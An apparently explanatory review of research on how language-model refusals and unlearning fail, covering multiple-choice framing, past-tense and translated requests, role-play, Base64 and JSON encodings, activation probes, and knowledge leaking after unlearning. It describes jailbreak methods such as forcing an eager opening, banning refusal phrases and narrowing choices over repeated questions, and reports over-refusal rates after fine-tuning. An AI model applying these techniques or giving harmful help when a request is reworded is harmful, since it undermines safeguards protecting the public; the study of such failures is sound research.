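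Results also varied widely between models. When asked to choose and explain in English, the six open-weight settings had an average severe rate of 83.7%, compared with 30.4% for the nine proprietary models. The table gives the ordinary attack success rate in English for six models, before and after Chen and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model refuse.

| Model | Plain question | Choose and explain | Same, with a refusal option |
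| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Giving the models a way to decline removed nearly all of the harmful answers from five of the six. These five could evidently still detect requests they should refuse, and they refused once that counted as a valid answer. Instructing GPT-4o in the system prompt to put safety first worked equally well, cutting its rate of harmful answers to 1.3%.

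Llama, by contrast, chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time, refused in its own words 33.3% of the time, and gave a harmful answer the remaining 64.7% of the time. The lack of a refusal option therefore cannot fully explain Llama's harmful answers. The causal evidence on attention heads also comes from Llama.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 look robust in the table, but they did much worse when Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 more questions in Chinese. GPT-5's highest rate in any format was 1.7% on the original Chinese questions, but 12.0% on Gemini's questions, 49.3% on Qwen's and 82.7% on its own. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate rose from 5.7% to 57.0%, 95.7% and 99.7% on the same three sets, respectively.

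Both models still refused most of the new questions in their plain form. GPT-5 gave harmful help on at most 5.3% of them, and Claude on at most 19.0%. The format clearly made a difference, but the near-100% figures call for caution because Chen and colleagues did not compute the severe rate for these sets, and they note that the wording may have been more ambiguous or closer to the line between harmful and acceptable. One redacted example of a successful attack on GPT-5 concerns how a party to an arrangement might avoid handing over promised incentives, which is dishonest but far less serious than a question about weapons.

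All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to the same companies' current models.

### How much the options supply

When a tester writes four harmful answers and asks the model to pick one, the model may contribute only the choice.

Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the options with harmless but plausible ones while keeping the harmful question, the instructions and the judge the same. Across four models and two languages, severe rates had ranged from 26.7% to 71.0%. With the harmless options, they fell to between 0.0% and 2.0%. The models mostly still picked an option, but they did not add harmful material of their own. In another test, the researchers removed the options from GPT-4o's prompt but kept the request to answer and explain. The attack success rate in Chinese dropped from 31.0% to 8.7%, which was still higher than the 1.0% for the plain question.

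The harmful replies therefore depended heavily on the harmful options. The models added something when they explained their choices, because the severe rate excludes replies that only restate an option. But the judge was not instructed to check whether the added reasoning is correct. The questions also have no right answer, so accuracy cannot measure knowledge.

They did find that GPT-4o's choices were not random. When they shuffled the options and the model gave a harmful answer both times, it picked the same one in 66.7% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This fairly stable preference could come from real knowledge of what works, or just from a sense of which option sounds most plausible.

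WMDP is better suited to measuring knowledge, because experts decided which option is correct. But even there, a single choice among four equally likely options gives the user at most 2 bits of information (log₂ 4), and only if the right answer is on the list. Someone who has no idea where Mirela Oostkamp was born might not think to include Trieste.

Even if each choice reveals little, that is not much of a safeguard against a patient user who can list the candidates and ask repeatedly. Suppose the user divides a list of 64 cities into four groups of 16 and asks the model to pick one. The user then divides that group into four and asks again, and after three rounds one city remains. If the model has an independent 80% chance of choosing correctly in each round, the user ends up with the right city about 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with about 1.6% by guessing.

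### Probes and rankings of refused estimates

Comparisons can also reveal information about numbers a model refuses to state. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied whether a model's activations contain estimates of the quantities it refuses to give, and whether those estimates match its answers when it compares two items. They asked three small chat models (Yi-6B and two versions of Gemma 2) for numbers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Typical questions were about average IQ, divorce rates and dishonesty.

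The models refused 63% of these questions on average, so the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers. They then gave the model a harmless sentence that only named the country, occupation or person, and recorded its activations at the last token. For each layer they fitted a probe by ridge regression:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Here each row of A holds the activations for one item, y holds the numbers from the jailbroken answers, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights w from growing too large. To predict the answer for a new item, the probe multiplies that item's activations by w.

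For occupations, the larger Gemma model's predictions correlated at around 0.7 with its jailbroken answers for most questions, and sometimes above 0.9. The two smaller models had lower correlations, though many were still around 0.6. The harmless sentence never mentions IQ or divorce, so the estimates must depend on something the model represents whenever it reads the name of an occupation. The reported figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report the layer that did best on the test items.

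They also trained probes on the base models, which have not had refusal training and answer without a jailbreak. Many of these probes worked nearly as well on the chat models. This is probably their best evidence for the suppression view, because the probes predicted what the chat model would say under a jailbreak without being trained on any jailbroken answers. Transfer was much weaker for political leaders and invented people. The result for invented people is somewhat reassuring, since a model has no knowledge of them to keep.

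For the comparisons, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the models which of two items had more of some quality, using 15,000 random pairs for each question. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from pairwise results. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes its use on language models' choices to place texts on a hidden scale. Each item i has a score θᵢ, and the formula, which *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) gives with an extra scaling factor, is:

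P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A computer then searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a model refuses to give the page counts of Oostkamp's three novels, A, B and C, but will say which of two is longer. It picks A over B in 8 out of 10 tries, and B over C in 8 out of 10. A win rate of 0.8 requires a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If C has a score of 0, then B has 1.39 and A has 2.77. The formula predicts that the model would pick A over C 94% of the time, even though nobody has asked it to compare those two.

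This is why a sample of pairs can be enough to rank everything. But the scores give only an order and some idea of the gaps. Adding 100 to all three would change none of the predictions, and a user can't work out a page count from the scores alone. They would need to know the length of at least two of the novels to make even a rough guess at the third.

Scores can also become unstable when the comparisons are sparse, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns. With 15,000 pairs, each country appears in about 135 comparisons and each occupation in about 32, but each political leader in only about 13. Language models may also favour an item because it comes first or second. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects for this before fitting the scores, but Shrivastava and Holtzman describe no such correction. Both problems are more likely to add noise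 to the rankings than to create false agreement with the probes.

### Whether the models "actively use" these estimates

Shrivastava and Holtzman state in their abstract that the refused information is "actively used" by the chat models. Their evidence is that the probes' predictions agree with the Bradley-Terry scores. For the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation (which compares only the order of items) was above 0.7 for both the IQ of occupations and their share of women.

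The claim goes beyond this evidence because the comparisons came from a jailbreak too. A role-play prompt failed on this task, and only a prompt with worked examples succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that two kinds of jailbroken answer are consistent, but it doesn't show that refused estimates influence what a model tells an ordinary user, such as the career advice in the paper's hypothetical example. To save computation, the researchers didn't run the comparisons without a jailbreak, so the share that the models would have refused is unknown.

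The probe might also be detecting prestige instead of estimated IQ. If a model associates certain occupations with prestige, that one association could produce both its IQ estimates and its comparisons. To show that the model uses the representation the probe found, researchers would have to change that representation and check whether the comparisons change too, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. The body of the paper is worded more cautiously than the abstract and uses the phrase "preliminary confidence".

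The larger Gemma model refused only 10% of direct questions about the share of women in an occupation, so one of the two best results mostly involves information the model didn't refuse to give. It refused 80% of direct questions about IQ, which makes the IQ result more relevant here.

Most of these questions have no reliable answer, but published figures exist for a few of the quantities. The smaller Gemma model refused 83% of questions about countries' populations and all of those about infant mortality. Comparing its jailbroken answers and its rankings with official statistics would have shown whether the refused answers contained knowledge or just guesses and stereotypes.

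### What a correct choice proves

Unlike those questions, WMDP has an answer key, so it allows a rough estimate of hidden knowledge. Qwen refused 67 of the WMDP questions at least once when asked without options, but answered 40 of them correctly when given options. Random guessing would get about 17 right. If Qwen guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its 60% accuracy means that it knew about (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 47%, of the answers. Hints in the options would make this estimate too high.

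Enough correct choices are therefore good evidence that a model knows about topics it sometimes refuses to discuss. They are weaker evidence that it could give the answer unaided, since recognising a term is easier than producing it. Epifantsev and colleagues counted refusals in the open replies but did not score the other replies for accuracy. Scoring them would be a useful check, and it is possible even for a question that Llama refused six times out of ten, since four answers remain.

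A correct choice is poor evidence about whether a model would refuse the open question, because when the instructions demand a bare letter, a model that would refuse and one that would answer in full can give the same reply. Giving the letter is also not clearly a safeguard failure, since on most WMDP questions it gives the user very little information and refusing might well count as over-refusal. The replies Chen and colleagues collected are more worrying, since many contain a paragraph defending a harmful plan, but most of the models they retested stopped giving such replies when refusal was offered as an option.

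## Whether refusal carries over to past tense, fiction, other languages and code

Unlike a multiple-choice test that accepts only a letter, a request put in the past tense, in another language, or as fiction or code lets the model refuse in its usual words. A harmful answer therefore means the model's refusals did not carry over to the new format.

### Two explanations for the gap

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text than refusal training, so a model learns to follow instructions in many formats in which it has rarely or never seen a refusal. It then answers harmful requests in those formats as if they were harmless.

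Their clearest example is Base64, an encoding that makes text look like a random string of characters. They put 32 harmful requests to each model and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the requests in plain text and 34% when both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear. A format can only get around refusal training if the model understands it, so more capable models may be vulnerable to more formats.

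The second reason is *competing objectives*. Models are trained to predict text well, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its reply by agreeing enthusiastically. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then unlikely to come next. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of harmful requests when told to open this way, but to only 6% when told to open with a plain greeting. It gave such answers to 25% when the prompt forbade the usual wording of refusals, and to 0% when those rules were reversed. The test used only 32 requests, so these differences, seven answers against two and eight against none, are rough estimates.

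The instruction to reply with only a letter, which had a large effect on Llama, fits this second explanation well. Broader training data could fix a mismatch, but Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models won't remove a conflict within the training objective itself. They had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence for both explanations as indirect.

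### Asking about the past

Questions about the past are a good test of mismatched generalisation because they need no persona, encoding or rules about the reply. If a model declines to say where Mirela Oostkamp lives, a user could ask where she lived in the early 2020s and might well get an address that is still correct.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request, then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the attack success rates, judged by GPT-4 unless noted otherwise.

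| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge | Future tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
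| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The paper does not report how many tries the direct requests had. If they had only one, the past-tense requests had an advantage, but probably a small one. A direct request with an independent 1% chance per try would succeed 18% of the time in 20 tries, far below GPT-4o's 88%. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense try, so the number of tries explains little of the jump for that model.

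The choice of judge matters more. For GPT-4o in the past tense, the GPT-4 judge gives 88%, the Llama-3 judge 65% and a rule-based judge 73%. The Llama-3 judge is told to count a reply as unsafe only if it contains specific details of what the user asked for, which may be why its rates are lower. The rule-based judge looks the least reliable, because it puts GPT-4o mini at 34% on direct requests, while the other two put it at 1%. All three judges find more harmful answers in the past tense for all eight models in the main experiment, but the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is either about a quarter or about a half, depending on which language model is the judge.

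Llama-3 8B's low rate is also hard to compare with the rest, because it ran with a system prompt designed to strengthen refusals while the other models used their defaults.

R2D2's developers had trained it against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request, but it still gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests when they were put in the past tense. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. Such strings, made for another model, worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% with the newer GPT-4o. But according to the same judge, past-tense questions worked on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o.

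The success rate also depended on the subject. It was close to 100% for most models on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words. They also noticed that the method works less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

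I take the poem as one example of how rewording a request can change the task. A request to write a defamatory article becomes a question about how people wrote such articles, and a general answer does less harm than the article would. Answering the new question may therefore be correct.

 The judges scored each reply against the original request, which limits this problem without removing it.

### Unfamiliar wording or a learned rule

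Andriushchenko and Flammarion (ICLR 2025) favour the coverage view's explanation, that past-tense requests work because their wording is unfamiliar, but the future-tense results complicate it. Future-tense rewordings also differ from a direct request, yet they worked less often than past-tense ones on all ten models, and hardly at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either the training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models treat history as less harmful.

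Results from the two o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, provide some evidence for the second possibility. In successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, and the model often went on to answer because the question was about history. A model that had failed to recognise the request would not have included this. However, such summaries may not reflect what actually drives the answer, and these observations come from examples, with no count of how often the pattern occurred.

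OpenAI also ran a separate filter in front of the o1 models. It blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the gap is not limited to refusal training. Many of the o1 answers that got through were generic, such as advice on how to write an article when the request was for the article itself.

### Training on past-tense refusals

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, training the model on past-tense examples should fix it. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions, each paired with a short refusal. The questions came from 50 of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and they tested the model on the other 50. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from refusing everything, and measured how often it refused JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

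| Refusals in the training mix | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix has the same number of refusals, so only the amount of ordinary conversation varies, from about 900 examples in the last row to about 19,000 in the 2% mix. With little ordinary conversation to balance the refusals, the model declined most harmless requests. The 2% mix may be the most useful, since it cut harmful answers by two thirds and raised over-refusal by only three points. For comparison, Llama-3 8B had a similar attack success rate (27%) and refused 19% of harmless requests.

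The fine-tuned model refused past-tense versions of requests it had not been trained on, so it learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But a single model had rewritten both the training and test requests in the same style. The harmless requests were matched to the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the experiment can't show whether the fine-tuned model also began refusing ordinary questions about history. The researchers also don't report whether the training helped with the future tense or any other format.

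### Tense in models from late 2025

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful prompts based on risks in Nigeria, including online fraud, exam cheating, tampering with electricity meters, homemade firearms and election manipulation. Each prompt appeared in four versions in both English and Hausa, a major West African language, for a total of 480 prompts per model. The versions were present, past, future, and "temporal displacement", which used more convoluted references to time. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies.

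The table gives the share of unsafe replies for three of the four versions, worked out from the safety rates in the paper.

| Model | English, present | English, past | English, future | Hausa, present | Hausa, past | Hausa, future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
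| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 51.7% | 78.3% | 23.3% |

Across models and languages, 60.0% of the present-tense prompts already produced an unsafe reply, compared with 0% or 1% for most models in the 2024 study. Many of the prompts behind the 60.0% figure are about things like cheating in exams, which models may treat as much less serious than the requests in JailbreakBench. The judge and its rubric were also different, so the gap doesn't show that models had become far less safe.

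A fairer comparison looks at what happened to the requests that a model handled safely when asked directly:

share of safe replies lost = (rate in the new format − direct rate) / (100% − direct rate)

This is (57 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 57%, for GPT-4o's first try in 2024. On the English past-tense prompts, it is 73% for GPT-5.1, 69% for Gemini 3 Pro and 63% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Because the prompts and judges differed, these figures can't show that the problem has grown, but they give no sign that developers had closed the gap by the end of 2025.

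The judge seems reliable enough for a difference of this size. Two human experts labelled a sample of 270 replies, and the judge agreed with their labels on 234. In 26 of the 36 disagreements, the judge rated a harmful reply safe. A second check suggests that it was lenient towards models from its own family. In a subset of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, it rated 26% safe, while GPT-4o rated only 18% safe.

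Requests in the future tense drew unsafe replies less often than direct requests did, which was not the case in 2024. Said and Sani attribute the lower rate to refusals. Part of the drop may come from the question itself, since a vague forecast of how students will cheat in ten years contains little that the judge would mark as unsafe.

Rephrasing requests in the past tense also gets past refusals in models that generate images. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested the JailbreakBench requests on GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and the open model SDXL. If a model refused, an automated procedure strengthened the historical framing and tried again, for up to eight steps. The detailed results give success rates of 56%, 69% and 88% respectively, but the abstract gives 67%, 83% and 100%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

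Those results also don't include direct requests, so they can't show how much the past tense added. They do support the earlier ordering, with plain past-tense prompts at 41%, 57% and 71% and future-tense prompts at 20%, 30% and 40%. Mukhopadhyay also found that mechanically changing the verbs worked much worse than having a language model rewrite the request. This suggests that the historical framing matters more than the grammar, which is again better explained by a learned rule about history than by unfamiliar verb forms.

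### Other languages

In 2023, translating a request was one of the simplest ways around GPT-4's refusals. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that under 1% of a set of harmful requests succeeded in English, compared with nearly half in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

An attacker who could try several low-resource languages succeeded on about 79% of the requests. Much of the increase over using a single language probably comes from the extra tries, since two independent tries that each work half the time would succeed at least once in 75% of cases.

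Hmong and Guarani had lower success rates because GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English, not because it refused more often. At some intermediate level of skill, the model seems to have known a language well enough to help but not well enough to refuse. If so, better language skills could eventually close the gap in refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect refusals to carry over between languages, and cite evidence that preference training in English carries over to other languages.

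The Hausa results fit this account for two of the three models. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to direct requests in Hausa than in English. GPT-5.1 gave far more, with 70.0% of its replies unsafe in Hausa and 38.3% in English, so its rate of safe replies fell by about half (51%).

Said and Sani describe Claude's result as a "reverse linguistic vulnerability" and suggest that uncertainty about Hausa makes the model more cautious. The evidence for this is thin. With 60 prompts in each combination of language and tense, a difference of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. Claude's differences are 8 points in the present tense and 7 in the past. The difference reaches 20 points only in the future tense, and that is one of a dozen such comparisons. GPT-5.1's 32-point gap in the present tense is much harder to explain as chance.

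The paper's count of replies that went from safe in English to unsafe in Hausa conflicts with its other figures. It reports 35 such replies across all three models, 18 of them from GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 gave 109 safe replies in English and 74 in Hausa, so at least 35 must have changed for that model alone. The rates by language and tense are consistent with each other and are more reliable.

Hausa is only one language, and the native speakers who wrote the prompts used its formal, standard variety. Said and Sani expect street Hausa and Hausa mixed with other languages to produce more unsafe replies, but they did not test either.

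### Fiction, role-play and verse

A fictional request can weaken refusals in both ways Wei and colleagues describe. It may differ from the examples in refusal training, and it gives the model the added goal of staying in character or finishing the scene.

The most effective of four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website got GPT-4 to give on-topic answers to 75% of the 32 harmful requests and 86% of a larger set of 317. Two others reached 50% and 53%. The fourth, which also gave the model a villainous persona, got no on-topic answers when it came from the user but reached 53% as a system prompt, so a persona is not enough by itself. The successful prompts also contained long lists of instructions and dictated how the reply should begin, so these rates don't isolate the effect of fiction.

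Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none of the requests under three of these role-play prompts and 9% under the fourth. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same formats, so the training seems to have taught it to avoid the format itself, just as training on past-tense refusals might teach a model to avoid questions about history. The training also did not protect Claude from other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried worked.

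Asking for a poem had a much smaller effect. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each gave an on-topic reply to four of the 32 poem requests, compared with one for GPT-4 and none for Claude v1.3 when asked directly.

"On-topic" is a lenient standard for stories and poems. Suppose a model that declines questions about Oostkamp writes a scene in which a radio host introduces her. If the host says she grew up by the sea, the scene is on-topic but reveals almost nothing, whereas mentioning Trieste would reveal the fact. Wei and colleagues did not score quality or accuracy, although they say the answers often seemed informative. A test of fiction needs to record harmful themes and usable detail separately. For some requests, such as one for a hateful poem, the theme itself is the harm, so the distinction doesn't apply.

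The convoluted "temporal displacement" prompts, some of which involve time travel, are the closest to fiction in the tests of late-2025 models. In English, they raised GPT-5.1's rate of unsafe replies from 38.3% to 60.0%, but changed the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus by less than four percentage points. But the prompts are questions with no characters or plot, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would respond to a request for a story.

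### Programs and data structures

A typical refusal example pairs a request in ordinary prose with a polite sentence declining it. A request inside a program may have no sentence that openly asks for anything, with its subject split between a variable name, a comment and a table heading. The natural continuation is also a value or another line of code, and in the pretraining data an apology very rarely interrupts a program. If Oostkamp's birthplace is the blank entry in a table of writers, a refusal would break the pattern that "Trieste" completes.

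Both explanations therefore predict leaks in code. Wei and colleagues tested JSON, a format that programs use to store and exchange data, but not whole programs. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 53% of the requests when the prompt used JSON with worked examples, and to 34% when it imposed JSON as a style. Claude v1.3's rates were 0% and 9%.

Claude was more vulnerable than GPT-4 to prompts that split sensitive words into fragments, as a program might split text. GPT-4 first picked out the words likely to alert a filter, and the prompt presented them in pieces. Claude gave on-topic answers to 59% of these requests and GPT-4 to 34%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the prompts. As with Base64, the method works only on a model capable enough to reassemble the request.

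The encoding results also suggest that the form of the reply matters. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 9% of the requests when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. Putting a request inside a program also changes both the input and the expected output, so refusal may carry over less well to such requests than to a translated question with an ordinary reply.

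### How the formats compare

The table sets the direct rate beside the rate in each format, with one try per request.

| Format | Results from 2023 and 2024 | Said and Sani, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past tense | GPT-4o: 1% to 57% | GPT-5.1: 38% to 83%; Gemini 3 Pro: 73% to 92%; Claude 4.5 Opus: 60% to 85% |
| Another language | GPT-4: under 1% to nearly half, in Zulu or Scots Gaelic | In Hausa, GPT-5.1: 38% to 70%; Gemini 3 Pro: 73% to 67%; Claude 4.5 Opus: 60% to 52% |
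| Role-play (best prompt) | GPT-4: 3% to 75%; Claude v1.3: 0% to 0% | Not tested |
| Verse | GPT-4: 3% to 12%; Claude v1.3: 0% to 12% | Not tested |
| JSON with worked examples | GPT-4: 3% to 53%; Claude v1.3: 0% to 0% | Not tested |

Putting requests in the past tense has the most consistent effect, since it raised the success rate on every text model in both studies. Changing the language had a large effect on GPT-4 in 2023, but the effect now seems to depend on the developer. Role-play and JSON worked very well on one model from 2023 and not at all on another, which suggests that training choices matter more than the formats themselves.

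Combining formats can make a large difference when each has a modest effect alone. Wei and colleagues combined several techniques that had each worked on 22% to 38% of the requests with GPT-4, and the combination worked on 94%. But when one format already defeats most refusals, adding another has little effect. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 83.3% of the past-tense prompts in English and 85.0% in Hausa.

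The rates for role-play, verse and JSON come from models that are now more than three years old, so they are not reliable evidence about current ones. The figures for tense and language come from late-2025 models, which also have successors, so they may be out of date too. To measure how far the gaps have closed, a study would need to put the same requests to current models in all four formats, allow the same number of tries in each, and use a judge that separates harmful themes from usable detail.

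## Whether unlearning carries over to other wordings, languages and chained questions

Asking a refusal-trained model in a new format only tests whether it still refuses. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so a genuine leak in any format means the unlearning was incomplete.

Tests of whether unlearning carries over have used several kinds of knowledge, and a result for one kind may not apply to another. Models learn hazardous knowledge and facts about famous people during pretraining, from text that words them in many ways. They learn facts about invented authors during a short round of fine-tuning, usually from a single wording, so an unlearning method may have much less to remove.

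### Rewording questions about hazardous knowledge

Doshi and Stickland reported in 2024 that changing the prompt, or fine-tuning on unrelated data, could bring back unlearned knowledge. They suggested that unlearning might mainly suppress a model's outputs. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, drew on Doshi and Stickland's rewordings to test eight unlearning methods on versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, or removed the technical terms. In other versions, they put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before the unchanged question.

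The original Zephyr model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with either RMU or a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), it scored about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The ELM model nearly always replied with one of the four letters, usually a wrong one. The RMU model gave a letter only 40% of the time, but about 40% of those letters were right. Jang and colleagues gave each reply without a letter the 25% expected from a guess, so the RMU model's overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

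The RMU model might therefore have retained more knowledge than its correctly formatted answers showed. To check, the researchers also scored each model on the letter it rated highest, regardless of what it wrote. These scores closely tracked those from the written replies, so they concluded that badly formatted answers masked little knowledge. Both results make sense if the RMU model mostly produced a valid letter on the questions it could still answer.

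Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question had an unusually large effect, raising the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%. The retained share is (57.3 − 25)/(66.5 − 25), or about 78%, compared with about 12% for the plain question. The 66.5 is the original model's score on the plain question, but strictly the calculation should use its score with the same Hindi text. If that text made the questions harder for the original model, the true retained share is above 78%.

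This leak is hard to dismiss as an artefact, because irrelevant text contains no hint about the answer, so it would not help a model that had lost the biology. It is some of the clearest evidence that an unlearning method left most of the knowledge in place. Nobody has explained why Hindi worked so much better than the other rewordings. Jang and colleagues suggest checking whether the way the text splits into tokens disrupts what the model learned to suppress.

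The probes also gave different results for the two methods. After RMU, they detected no meaningful information about the answers. In the ELM model, they detected the answers well when the prompt began with Hindi text. A developer who ran probes only on the plain questions could therefore have underestimated how much knowledge remained.

RMU, Representation Rerouting and PullBack & proJect resisted all the rewordings and preserved the model's general abilities. TAR, RepNoise, gradient difference, and a version of RMU with adversarial training also resisted them but lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so part of their resistance may come from a weaker model. Jang and colleagues' results for the first three methods contradict their conclusion that methods which preserve general abilities remain vulnerable to prompt attacks, although the conclusion is true of ELM.

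The results suggest that RMU remains effective when multiple-choice questions are reworded, including in one translation. Because every question in this test came with answer options, the results can't show whether an RMU model would explain the same biology without them.

### How the format used for unlearning matters

If the coverage view is right, an unlearning method should work best in the format used in its training. Ye and colleagues tested this with questions about famous people, whom the model had learned about in pretraining. They measured how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions.

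Rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply "I don't know", cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about the person to be forgotten cut that probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple choice.

The multiple-choice figures understate the effect of unlearning, because a model that knew nothing would still give the correct letter a probability of about 25%, so the reduction can't reach 100%. If the original model gave the correct letter a probability of 90%, complete forgetting would cut it by 72%. On that assumption, gradient ascent achieved 28% of the largest possible reduction and rejection tuning achieved 7%. The gap between formats is smaller than in the raw figures, but it is still large.

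These are the gaps between tasks and between tokens that Ye and colleagues describe. Direct preference optimisation followed the pattern of rejection tuning, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) followed that of gradient ascent.

Producing these leaks took very little skill. Ye and colleagues assumed a user who only types simple questions in different formats, without optimised prompts or access to the weights.

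### Five types of question about invented authors

Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, ran a broader test of wording on TOFU's invented authors. They unlearned 20 authors and put each of the 400 questions about them to the model through 11 prompts of five types:

- **Original:** the question as it appeared in training.
- **Paraphrase:** the same question in other words.
- **Indirect:** a general request for information about the author.
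- **Clue:** the question as an incomplete fact or a request for a missing piece.
- **Extraction:** an explicit request to recover, reproduce or guess the answer.

Yu and colleagues measured the share of replies that contain the exact answer, and also word overlap, which is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. The table gives both measures for all five types together and for extraction prompts alone. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Cascade, Yu and colleagues' own method, tries to weaken the knowledge inside the model as well as in its output.

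| Model | Exact answer, all types | Exact answer, extraction | Word overlap, all types | Word overlap, extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 17.75% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 9.42% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

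The second row is the most useful because it shows how a model scores when it has nothing to leak. This model never saw these authors, but its overlap is 0.304, presumably because any fluent reply repeats the author's name and some common words. NPO's overlap of 0.268 is below this baseline, though Yu and colleagues point out that it could be partial recovery that exact matching misses. By this comparison, NPO shows no sign of a leak and RMU very little. SimNPO clearly leaks, since it still gives more than half as many exact answers as the model did before unlearning.

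Cascade's overlap is far below that of the model not trained on the authors. This may be good for secrecy, but it misses the classical aim of unlearning, which is to make a model behave as if it had never had the knowledge. Extraction strength measures how readily a model reproduces the protected text under probing. With Qwen3-4B, Cascade scores 0.47, compared with 0.83 before unlearning and 0.09 for the model not trained on the authors. Yu and colleagues report extraction strength separately and leave it out of the combined forgetting score on which Cascade ranks first.

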